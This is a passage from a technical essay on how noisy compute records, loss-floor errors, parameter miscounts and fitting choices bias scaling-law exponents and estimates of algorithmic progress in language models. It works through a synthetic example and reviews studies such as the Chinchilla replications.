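The forward regression of loss on compute gives an exponent that is too low. A second regression, with the variables swapped, gives one that is too high. Its slope is cov(w, y) divided by var(y), and it measures the change in log compute per unit of log excess loss. To compare it with the forward slope, take its reciprocal. Under the same assumptions as before, and dropping the minus sign, this is

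[γ² var(x) + var(e)] / [γ var(x)] = γ + var(e) / (γ var(x))

The extra term cannot be negative, so the reverse estimate is at least γ. In the synthetic example it is 0.15 + 0.0025/0.15, or about 0.167. The true value therefore lies between 0.12 and 0.167. The lower bound would be correct if all the scatter came from the loss, and the upper bound if it all came from errors in compute. Halving the excess loss would take about 320 times as much compute at the lower bound and about 64 times as much at the upper bound, compared with a true factor of about 100.

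Erickson (1993), in *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation*, credits these bounds to the statistician Corrado Gini, in 1921. *Measurement Error without Exclusion* (2018) lists Frisch's 1934 book as another early source. Frisch related the "true" regression to the lines that least squares gives when it minimises residuals in different directions. *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach* (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, 2011) quotes his student Trygve Haavelmo, who said the book was partly a protest against mechanical use of least squares. Frisch also distrusted standard errors, and wrote to the statistician Harold Hotelling in 1933 that they could make results look more exact than they were.

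Hausman notes that the forward estimate divided by the reverse estimate equals the regression's R², so R² is a quick way to judge how wide the bounds are. Here it is 0.12/0.167 = 0.72. Noise in the outcome does not bias the forward slope, but it raises the reverse estimate, which is the upper bound. If the scatter in log excess loss were 0.15 instead of 0.05, the upper bound would be 0.30.

Controlling for the date widens the bounds from both sides. In the synthetic example they become 0.075 and 0.217, so halving the excess loss could take between 25 and 10,000 times as much compute. Erickson finds that researchers rarely use the bounds because in typical data they are too far apart to be useful. Leaving out the date brings the bounds much closer together, but they may no longer contain the true value, because improving methods give e a trend that correlates it with x. Hausman notes that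 in time series a high R² often means that measurement error matters little, but this is not very reassuring when R² is high because compute and performance both rise over time.

The bounds are attractive because they can be calculated without knowing the size of the error. They assume a straight-line relation, controls measured without error, and an error in compute that is unrelated to both true compute and e. They apply to the slopes in very large samples, so in practice each bound needs a margin for sampling noise. The bounds still hold under Berkson error, because the true slope then equals the lower bound.

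AI data are most likely to break the condition that u and e are unrelated, because people guess compute from performance. If the correlation between u and e could be anything, no bounds exist, but Erickson shows that limiting it can give bounds. In the synthetic example without a date control, if overestimates of compute go with better performance than compute predicts, with a correlation of at most 0.5, the bounds widen only to 0.116 and 0.172. With a limit of 0.8, they are 0.10 and 0.20. The bounds disappear once the limit reaches 0.85, the correlation between recorded compute and performance. With the date included, they disappear at 0.59.

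Leamer and Klepper (1984), in *Consistent Sets of Estimates for Regressions with Errors in All Variables*, handle several noisy inputs by running one regression per variable, with each in turn as the outcome, and then solving every fitted equation for the original outcome. If each coefficient has the same sign in all the solved equations, the true set of coefficients is some weighted average of the fitted sets. If any signs differ, the data do not bound the coefficients. In the case above with equal effects and noise in both counts, the signs agree when the scatter in log excess loss is 0.05, but each coefficient could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.26. When the scatter rises just above 0.10, or about 26 percent of excess loss, the signs differ and the bounds disappear. Leamer and Klepper show that outside information about the size of the errors can restore them.

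## How a flattened slope inflates estimates of algorithmic progress

To estimate algorithmic progress, researchers usually regress performance on compute and release date, then divide the date coefficient by the compute coefficient. Noisy compute figures shrink the compute coefficient and enlarge the date coefficient, and both errors inflate the estimate.

### The bias formula

Suppose that better methods have the same effect as p extra orders of magnitude of compute each year. A model released in year t with true log compute x then has log excess loss

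y = a − γ(x + pt) + e

The sum x + pt is the logarithm of what researchers call effective compute. The compute coefficient is −γ and the date coefficient is −γp, so dividing the date coefficient by the compute coefficient gives p.

Let g be the growth of compute in orders of magnitude a year, and r the reliability ratio of recorded compute when the regression includes the date. Classical error reduces the compute coefficient to −rγ. It does not change the overall trend, in which log excess loss falls by γ(p + g) a year. Growing compute now explains only rγg of that fall, and the date coefficient takes the rest, γ(p + g − rg). Dividing by rγ gives

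estimated progress = p/r + g(1 − r)/r

The p/r term is real progress, inflated by the small denominator. The remainder is compute growth misattributed to better methods. Adding g to both sides shows that the estimated growth of effective compute is the true growth divided by r.

In the synthetic example, r is 0.5 and g is 0.6. With a true exponent of 0.15 and no improvement in methods, log excess loss would fall by 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 a year. The fitted exponent of 0.075 accounts for 0.075 × 0.6 = 0.045 of this, so the fit assigns the other 0.045 to the date. Dividing that by the fitted exponent gives 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, so the methods appear to become about four times as efficient every year even though they never changed.

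| Reliability ratio with date | Apparent yearly gain if there is no progress | Apparent yearly gain if true progress is threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (perfect records) | none | 3-fold |
| 0.8 | 1.4-fold | 5.6-fold |
| 0.74 (all records Confident) | 1.6-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 (synthetic example) | 4-fold | 36-fold |
| 0.41 (all records Likely) | 7-fold | 107-fold |

Every row uses an assumed growth rate for compute of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. A dataset with a wider range of compute at each date would have a higher r and a smaller bias.

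### The 2024 estimate

The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, who adapted a method that Erdil and Besiroglu had developed for image recognition. They collected losses on three standard collections of text for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, and kept at most three models per paper. Their equation adds time to the Chinchilla law:

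L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−β_year × t)

Each penalty now shrinks with the date as well as with size or data. A year of progress has the same effect as raising ln D by β_year/β and ln N by α_year/α. The fitted ratios were 0.036/0.040 = 0.90 for data and 0.004/0.068 = 0.06 for parameters. Since C = 6ND, the two rates add up to 0.96, or a 2.6-fold gain in effective compute each year. Ho and colleagues resampled the data repeatedly and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which people usually round to three.

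Attenuation probably inflates this figure only moderately, because the models differ so much in size. About 80 percent of those with known compute lie between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 operations, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 orders of magnitude. If, as a rough guess, the date explains half of that variance and the records are as noisy as in the synthetic example, then r is about 0.83, and an estimate of 2.7-fold corresponds to true progress of about 1.8-fold. This calculation treats compute as a single input, but the fitted equation has two inputs.

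### When developers with better methods use more or less data

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a different objection. The equation assumes that all models of the same date have equally good methods, which would mean that in 2025 Anthropic's were no better than those of a university laboratory. In reality their quality varies, and developers decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in small experiments. To study the consequences, Whitfill drops the floor and the parameter term and writes

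ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

where ε is a model's advantage in methods over the average for its date. Nobody records ε. Let c be the covariance of ln D with ε, V the variance of ln D around its time trend, and g now the growth rate of data. The bias in estimated progress is then

bias = −(p + g) × c / (V + c)

In the note's theorem, the bias has the opposite sign to c if data grow over time, β and p are positive, and c is greater than −V. When developers with better methods also use more data, the regression counts gains from their methods as gains from data and understates progress.

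The sign of c is hard to know. It would be positive if developers with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, and negative if developers that can already win with a modest dataset have little reason to pay for a larger one. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45 percent a year. The regression gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. According to the note, the size of the bias depends heavily on how much quality is assumed to vary.

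Classical measurement error is the special case where c equals minus the variance of the error. If a record overstates a model's log data by u, the model does worse than expected from the recorded value, just as if its methods were worse, so ε = −u. Then c, the covariance of the recorded value with ε, is −var(u), and V is the true variance around the trend plus var(u). Substituting these gives the formula derived above, a bias of (p + g)(1 − r)/r. Because c always exceeds −V here, classical error can only inflate progress.

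The biases from selection and measurement error can partly cancel. Suppose method quality in the synthetic example has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and a correlation of 0.5 with true compute's deviations from its trend. True threefold progress would then look like 1.3-fold with perfect records and sevenfold with noisy ones. Without selection, the noisy records would make it look like 36-fold.

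### The gap between 0.04 and 0.37

Whitfill argues that the bias may be large by comparing estimates of the data exponent, β. Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, give a β of around 0.37, although Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gave 0.28. The estimate from observational data was 0.04. Dividing the same date coefficient by 0.37 instead of 0.04 would make the growth rate about nine times lower. Whitfill calls this calculation very much a first pass. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

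But neither selection nor measurement error can plausibly explain the whole gap. Both leave the overall trend in loss unchanged, so correcting the slope upwards requires correcting the date coefficient downwards. If the true β is 0.37, the fitted values imply that true annual progress along the data term, in natural logarithms, was about 0.10 − 0.89g, where g is the annual growth in the log of dataset size. Progress would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 percent a year. They must have grown much faster than that when compute was doubling roughly every six months, so the correction would imply that methods got steadily worse, which is hard to believe.

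Ho and colleagues had noticed the discrepancy and attributed it to the range of their data. The Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling curves diverge for very small and very large training runs but have similar slopes in the middle, where most of the 2024 data lie. In a regression on those data, a low exponent with no floor is hard to distinguish from a higher exponent with a floor.

The loss floor, E, may also matter. The preferred version of the 2024 model sets it to zero, so the model's exponents describe raw loss, which falls more slowly than excess loss. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because versions with a floor produced similar exponents. That test is not very convincing, since they also report that they could not estimate the floor well from their data. But a missing floor would barely change the estimate of progress, because it shrinks the compute and date coefficients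 in roughly the same proportion and so hardly changes their ratio.

### Taking the slope from one family of models

A researcher can avoid much of the problem by estimating the compute slope separately, from models that share the same methods and have reliable compute figures. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues did this with three families of Meta's models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four members. They fitted

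capability = k × ln(compute) + b

within each family and averaged the slopes to get k = 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b, the quality of methods, for models at the frontier of capability, leaving out distilled ones. It rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

Noise in the other models' compute figures distorts the estimate much less under this approach, because those figures now enter only through b, which is an outcome.

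An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave an estimate of about 20-fold progress a year, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 40. Ho and colleagues report a date coefficient of 0.37, which implies a compute slope of about 0.12. Measurement error could explain the difference between 6-fold and 20-fold. A reliability ratio of 0.74, the value for Confident records in the synthetic example, would reduce a slope of 0.168 to 0.124 and turn 6-fold progress into about 18-fold. Measurement error may not be the cause, though, because anything else that lowered the slope to 0.12 would have a similar effect. When Ho and colleagues left out the date, the slope was 0.22 and estimated progress was only 2.7- to 3.5-fold, as one would expect if the slope included some of the benefit of better methods.

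The family approach has a different weakness, which is that twelve models determine k:

| Source of slope | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The overall range of 1 to 50 comes largely from k. Noisy compute records probably don't explain the differences between families, since the two ways of calculating compute for Llama 2-70B agreed to within 9 percent. Errors in the capability scores could easily matter, because each line has only four models. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it.

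### Following the cheapest model

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated progress without a scaling-law slope by tracking the lowest compute of any model that had reached each of several capability levels. That minimum fell 16-fold per year using the median across levels and about 60-fold using a weighted average. This method measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing capability, and it includes gains from distillation and from training after the main run, so its result should exceed the 2024 estimate even with perfect data.

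Measurement error can still inflate the estimate, because the method picks out models whose recorded compute is too low. If ten models all used the same compute, with errors like those in the synthetic example, the lowest recorded figure would on average be about one-sixth of the true one. If the models appeared one after another, the record low would keep falling even though nothing had improved. Scher, who describes this problem, found that a few wrong database entries had pushed an early version of the estimate to 200-fold.

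### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by training small models with and without particular innovations. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold cumulative gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred in 2024, but at small scale they could account for very little of it. LSTMs, an older architecture, needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same loss as modern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes gives a factor of 21.7, so the innovations partly overlap.

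The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the transformer. Extrapolating to compute budgets typical of 2023 gives an efficiency gain of 352-fold for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, and a further 3.7-fold for the later switch to the Chinchilla recipe. Including the smaller innovations brings the total gain to about 3,360-fold, revised from 6,930-fold in the abstract of the conference version. The two scale-dependent switches account for 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale.

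Better compute records would not remove this effect. Gundlach and colleagues knew the compute of their own runs, and a difference in exponents between two architectures is a property of the architectures. Because compute and date rise together, a regression on historical data attributes the growing advantage to the date. Measurement error could, however, explain the remaining gap between 3,360 and 22,000. A reliability ratio of 0.9 would make the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct look like the 2.7-fold gain of the 2024 study. Better data or untested innovations could explain the gap equally well. The reconstruction is also uncertain because, as Epoch AI points out, it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

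When gains depend on scale, algorithmic progress also has no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers of the same modern design. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their advantage over a slightly older type of transformer stays at twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the earlier version of the results to a fixed budget of 10^18 operations. Efficiency then doubles about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute grows as it did historically.

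This difference matters for the debate about a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. If past efficiency gains depended on growing compute, they are a poor guide to progress when compute is fixed. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds such an explosion in 49 percent of its simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

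Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the direction of this argument but expects the correction to be small for the figures that AI companies use internally. He guesses that they compare each new model with the scaling curve of their own recent methods, so compute has little time to grow between the two. In his invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of about threefold. At the 2025 budget of 10^25, the new methods would still have given a 2.5-fold gain. This reply does not apply to estimates that span a decade and a change of architecture. It also depends on his guess about company practice, and he asks companies to publish the data needed to check it. Such data would also avoid attenuation, because a company knows how much compute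 it used.

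## Exponents from controlled training experiments

A team that trains its own models knows their compute almost exactly. Even the approximation C = 6ND is off by at most about 10 percent, or 0.04 on a log10 scale. If the runs cover four orders of magnitude of compute evenly, errors of that size give a reliability ratio of about 0.999, so an exponent of 0.15 would be estimated as 0.1498. The errors that matter in controlled experiments come from the loss floor, the parameter counts, the fitting procedure and the choice of which models to train.

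### The loss floor

The exponent describes excess loss, but an experiment records raw loss, so the researcher has to subtract an estimate of the floor E. Let R be the true excess loss and suppose that the estimated floor is too high by δ. The researcher then plots log(R − δ) instead of log R. Since R falls as C^(−γ), differentiating with respect to log C gives

local exponent = γ × R / (R − δ)

If the estimated floor is too low, δ is negative and the fraction is below one. It shrinks as R falls, so the line flattens towards the larger models. If the floor is too high, the line steepens instead, and the logarithm stops existing once R reaches δ. With a true exponent of 0.15, an error of 0.05 in the floor has these effects:

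| Estimated floor | Local exponent at excess loss 1.0 | Local exponent at excess loss 0.25 | Slope between the two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too low | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.136 |
| Correct | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 0.05 too high | 0.158 | 0.188 | 0.169 |

The two points are a factor of 10,000 apart in compute. An error of 0.05 in the floor is only 3 percent of Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 1.69, but it noticeably changes the estimated compute needed to halve the excess loss. The true factor is about 100, but it would seem to be 166 if the floor were set too low and 61 if it were set too high.

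Leaving the floor out is the extreme case. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted the losses of six models from the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens. With a floor, the exponent on model size was nearly twice as large as without one, and the mean squared error was almost ten times smaller. Subtracting a floor before fitting a line is also risky, because it requires an extremely accurate estimate of the floor E, which usually comes only from fitting the whole curve.

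Most researchers therefore estimate the floor together with the exponent, which makes the exponent estimate less precise. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the floor is coupled to uncertainty about the slope. A higher floor with a steeper exponent gives almost the same curve. Over the range in the table, a curve with a floor 0.05 too high and an exponent of 0.169 can match the true curve at both ends and stay within 0.015 of it in between, which is less than one percent of the loss. For nine evenly spaced runs over that range, with noise of 0.01 in the loss, the standard error of the exponent is 0.002 if the floor is known and 0.011 if it is not. Getting the same precision without knowing the floor would take about 24 times as many runs.

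Errors from imperfect tuning do not average out, because imperfect tuning can only raise the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) lists a limited tuning budget as a source of error, alongside random starts and estimation noise. If imperfect tuning raises every loss by the same amount, the fitted floor absorbs it. But large models may be less well tuned, since each trial takes more compute, and the curve then flattens early. This lowers the fitted exponent when the floor is known. If the floor is also fitted, the flattening can instead raise the fitted floor and make the exponent too steep.

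### The Chinchilla fit and its replications

Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best model size grows with compute C as C^a, where a = β/(α+β). Two of their three methods estimated the best sizes from groups of training runs and gave values of a near 0.5, which implies that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The third method fitted the full loss formula and gave 0.454, with a confidence interval from 0.454 to 0.455. That fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although Chinchilla was trained on 20.

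In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered data for 245 runs from a chart, taking model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They dropped five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Quantity | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | over 400 | 240 |
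| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter exponent α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Allocation exponent a | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Compute exponent γ | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The last row follows from γ = αβ/(α+β). With the refitted values, halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute, compared with 88 times with the original values. The refit also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla and the other two methods. Its standard errors of 0.02 on α and β imply a standard error of at most about 0.01 on γ.

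The main cause was that the original code averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them. This made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best fit, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. It also stopped early on each resampled dataset used for the confidence interval, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a genuine interval of that width would have needed about 600,000 training runs. Rounding in the published formula added further error. Shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 overstates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a dataset of 10^11 tokens.

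Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, largely ruled out chart-reading error as the cause of the wider interval. Losses read from colours are accurate only to about 0.01, but their program decoded 115 runs from another chart in the Chinchilla paper, a vector image that plots loss on an axis and stores each point's position as a number. Their interval for a was about 0.045 wide, compared with about 0.001 in the original paper, and their central estimate was 0.50. They could also reproduce the narrow interval by starting every resampled fit from the original fit's solution, a common shortcut. Both replications use Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs, so they correct the statistics but don't show that another set of models would have the same exponents.

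Even the corrected interval is valid only if the loss formula has the right shape. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the recovered Chinchilla data with a small neural network instead of the formula and found a γ of 0.16, compared with 0.178 with the formula. The choice of function can therefore shift γ by more than its standard error. Fitting a separate data curve for each model size gave β values from about 0.3 to 0.6, apart from some outliers.

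### Miscounted parameters

A model's parameter count can be ambiguous even when its training compute is known almost exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the 50 model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper with sizes calculated from the models' dimensions. Sizes from the standard formula differed from the listed size for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A modified formula matched 44 of the 50. Fits to all three sets of counts gave much the same exponents and an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

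They then distorted the counts deliberately, to see how large an error the results could survive.

| Distortion of the parameter counts | Effect on the fitted α |
|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same factor | Almost none; the coefficient A adjusts |
| Add the same number to every count | Rises from 0.199 to 0.481 as the number goes from −40 million to +40 million |
| Stretch the counts around their geometric mean by a power s | Becomes α/s |
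| Multiply each count by random noise | Falls slowly and becomes much less certain |

The last row is ordinary attenuation. Adding a constant does more damage because it changes small models by a much larger percentage than big ones. Suppose the recorded count is N + c. A one percent rise in N then raises the recorded count by only N/(N + c) percent. The size penalty still falls by α percent, so its slope against the recorded count is

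local exponent = α × (N + c) / N = α × (1 + c/N)

With α = 0.35 and c = 40 million, the local exponent is 0.68 at 42 million parameters (the smallest Chinchilla model), 0.36 at one billion and 0.35 at 16 billion. Because the fit uses a single exponent for all sizes, the small models raise the estimate.

A similar error occurs in practice when researchers disagree about whether to count embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary. By the standard formula, embeddings make up 39 percent of the smallest Chinchilla model and 1 percent of the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work by Pearce and Song in which including embeddings raised the fitted exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

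Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's results are robust, which is fair for the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, but the compute exponent is less robust. If β stays at 0.37, their range for α implies a γ between 0.13 and 0.21. The ends of that range are extreme cases, since subtracting 40 million parameters leaves the smallest model with only 2 million.

### Bias from fitting parabolas

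One of Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods avoids the five-parameter fit, and companies including Meta and DeepSeek have adopted it. For each of several compute budgets, researchers train models of different sizes, fit a parabola to their losses against log N, and take its lowest point as the best size. They then regress log best size on log compute, and the slope is the estimate of a. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this method can give wrong results even when the losses contain no noise.

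The reason is that the true curve is lopsided. Let w be the natural logarithm of model size relative to the best size. At a fixed budget, a larger model gets fewer tokens, so the loss is

L = E + P × e^(−αw) + Q × e^(βw)

where P and Q are the size and data penalties at the best size. The slope is zero there, so αP = βQ. The third derivative at the same point is −α³P + β³Q, which equals αP(β² − α²). It vanishes only if α and β are equal. Otherwise the curve rises faster on one side than on the other, and the lowest point of the parabola misses the true minimum.

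This error alone does not change the exponent. It shifts the best model size by the same factor at every budget, which changes only the intercept of a line on logarithmic axes. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the web version of the study, gives the errors that result from extrapolating fits on budgets of 10^17 to 10^21 operations to 10^24. With the original Chinchilla exponents and model sizes from one-eighth to eight times the best, the method recommends 2.9 percent too few tokens. If α is three times β, it recommends 14 percent too few.

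The exponent itself is wrong when the range of sizes is off-centre by different amounts at different budgets. This happens easily because nobody knows the best size in advance. In one simulation by Czech and colleagues, the range was centred correctly at the smallest budget but drifted to three times the best token count at the largest. The drift tilted the fitted line, which changed a. Combined with unequal exponents, it produced errors of up to 35 percent in the recommended number of tokens.

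To estimate the cost, Czech and colleagues recovered Meta's published Llama 3 runs and extrapolated both the parabolas and a direct fit of the loss formula to the 3.8 × 10^25 operations of the largest Llama 3 model. The parabolas gave a token count about 60 percent higher than the direct fit. If the direct fit is correct, using the parabolas' count would waste 6.5 percent of the compute, which Czech and colleagues price at $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. Drift simulated on a Llama-like loss surface wasted only 0.2 percent, so it explains little of this waste. But the two methods nearly agreed once budgets with off-centre or weakly curved data were removed, which suggests that the parabolas caused the disagreement.

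To fix this, they fit the loss formula directly but make the search easier. For any given α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so least squares finds those three exactly, leaving only α and β to search over. In a noise-free test, this reduced the ratio of the steepest to the flattest curvature of the fitting error from 3.5 × 10^11 to about 11. The search is then much less likely to stop early, as happened in the original Chinchilla fit. A direct fit also yields γ, which the parabolas alone cannot do because *a* gives only the ratio of α to β.

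### Near-equivalent fits and the choice of models

A better optimiser cannot help if very different parameters fit the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied this problem using four published sets of training runs, including the Chinchilla and Llama 3 data. They fitted the loss formula in the usual way, from 3,125 starting points, and then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset.

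Part of this disagreement comes from the standard procedure, whose fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. The rest comes from real ambiguity, as on a synthetic dataset where two fits within 1 percent of the minimum disagreed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that divides the range of possible parameters into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error that each box could contain, and discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit. The remaining boxes give guaranteed limits on what near-optimal fits predict. These limits are not a confidence interval, because the 1 percent threshold does not correspond to any probability, but they show when many other exponents would have fit the data nearly as well as the reported one.

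Choosing different models to train can reduce the ambiguity. Many teams give every model the same number of tokens per parameter, k, so that D = kN. The two penalties then become

A × N^(−α) + B × k^(−β) × N^(−β)

If α and β are equal, this is a single power law, and the data determine only the combined coefficient A + Bk^(−α), so many pairs of A and B fit equally well. This resembles the problem of perfectly correlated inputs that worried Frisch, but it arises here even without measurement error. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, prove that when α and β are close but not equal, the instability of the fit grows as the inverse square of the gap between them.

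Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect of tying the amount of data to model size by training about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters on five collections of text. Across four scaling formulas, experiments that did not tie the two predicted the losses of held-out models better than an experiment with twelve fixed ratios of data to model size in 97.3 percent of comparisons. They also derived a test that a team can apply before training, using only the planned ratios and a rough value for the data exponent. Of 24 published experiments, 11 passed. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily, while one with four ratios between 20 and 200 failed. Most of the failures were narrow, which leaves the split between size and data uncertain but does not make the fit useless.

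Using a single ratio k of training tokens to parameters does less harm if only the compute exponent matters. Compute is then C = 6kN², so if α and β are equal, excess loss falls as C^(−α/2), and α/2 equals γ = αβ/(α+β). The experiment can then estimate γ even though it cannot separate A from B, but it still needs a wide range of compute to estimate the loss floor precisely.

### Using an experimental exponent for other models

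Despite these errors, an experimental exponent is often better than one estimated from noisy observational data. In the synthetic example, where methods improve threefold a year, a regression on recorded compute and date estimated 36-fold progress. Suppose the researcher instead fixes the exponent at 0.178, the value from the Chinchilla refit, which is almost a fifth above the true value of 0.15. Log excess loss falls by 0.16 a year, and dividing by 0.178 gives 0.91 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Subtracting the 0.6 that comes from growing compute leaves 0.31, or twofold progress, which is much closer to the true threefold than the regression's estimate.

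The substitution requires the same measure of performance. An exponent for loss cannot replace a slope for benchmark scores or a capability index, so Ho and colleagues took theirs from index scores for the Llama families. The training methods must also be similar, because they can change the exponent. In small experiments, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found an α of about 0.35 with standard settings and about 0.5 with a different rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a model's width. Those experiments also differed in input length and other settings, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if methods have changed the exponent over the years, one measured on a fixed recipe will be wrong for much of an observational dataset. Such changes may also contribute to the gap between the experimental and observational data exponents.

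Controlled experiments are also much smaller than the training runs of leading models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 7,000 times the largest fixed compute budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, and Kricheli and colleagues used far smaller models still. Small models also provide little information about the loss floor, which matters most for leading models because their loss is closest to it. An experimental exponent is therefore safest to apply to models trained with similar methods and with compute within, or not far above, the experiment's range.

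## Corrections when the size of the error is known or can be bounded

Observational data include far larger training runs than any published experiment, so it is worth trying to correct a slope fitted to noisy compute figures. Nearly all the available corrections need outside information about the size of the errors.

### Dividing by the reliability ratio

The simplest correction runs the attenuation formula backwards. Let w be recorded log compute and s² the variance of its errors, which the researcher must supply. Then

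corrected slope = fitted slope × var(w) / (var(w) − s²)

Statisticians call this a moment correction because it uses only variances and covariances, which are known as moments. In the synthetic example, it gives 0.12 × 1.25/(1.25 − 0.25) = 0.15, the true exponent. If the regression controls for the release date, var(w) is the variance left after removing the date trend, and the correction gives 0.075 × 0.5/(0.5 − 0.25) = 0.15.

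Correcting the slope makes it less precise. With 100 models, the standard error of the corrected exponent is about 0.011 without the date and 0.030 with it, compared with 0.005 and 0.010 for perfect records. With the date included, about 95 percent of samples would give an exponent between 0.09 and 0.21.

Those figures assume that the researcher knows the size of the errors. If the true standard deviation is 0.5 orders of magnitude but the researcher assumes something else, the correction can go badly wrong:

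| Assumed error in log10 compute | Exponent without date | Compute needed to halve excess loss | Exponent with date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 320 times | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.129 | 210 times | 0.091 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.150 | 100 times | 0.150 |
| 0.6 | 0.169 | 61 times | 0.268 |
| 0.7 | 0.197 | 34 times | 3.75 |

The third column uses the exponent from the regression without the date. The last column is much more sensitive to the assumed error because the variance left after removing the trend is only 0.5, and an error with a standard deviation of 0.7 would account for 0.49 of that 0.5. Estimates of algorithmic progress are just as sensitive. If methods actually improve threefold a year, the uncorrected regression gives 36-fold. Assuming an error of 0.3 lowers this to 15-fold, and assuming 0.6 gives no progress.

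The data can rule out some of these assumptions. Assuming an error of 0.7 gives an exponent of 0.197, which is above the upper bound of 0.167 from the reverse regression, so the error can't be that large. The largest error consistent with the bound is 0.59. This check is only useful when the points lie close to the line. If the scatter in log excess loss were 0.15 instead of 0.05, errors of up to 0.87 would be possible.

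In a small sample, var(w) − s² can be close to zero or negative. Warton, Wright and colleagues (2006), in *Bivariate line-fitting methods for allometry*, advise against correcting when it is negative until better measurements are available. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real*, had a similar problem when they corrected correlations between two scores of how hard an image is for an AI model to learn. The scores vary between training runs, so they divided each correlation by the square root of the product of the two estimated reliabilities. In 70 of 100 image classes, the corrected correlation was above one in magnitude, which is impossible. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This deliberately corrects too little, but it can't produce absurd values. For compute, the equivalent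 would be to assume an error near the low end of the plausible range.

### Finding the size of the error

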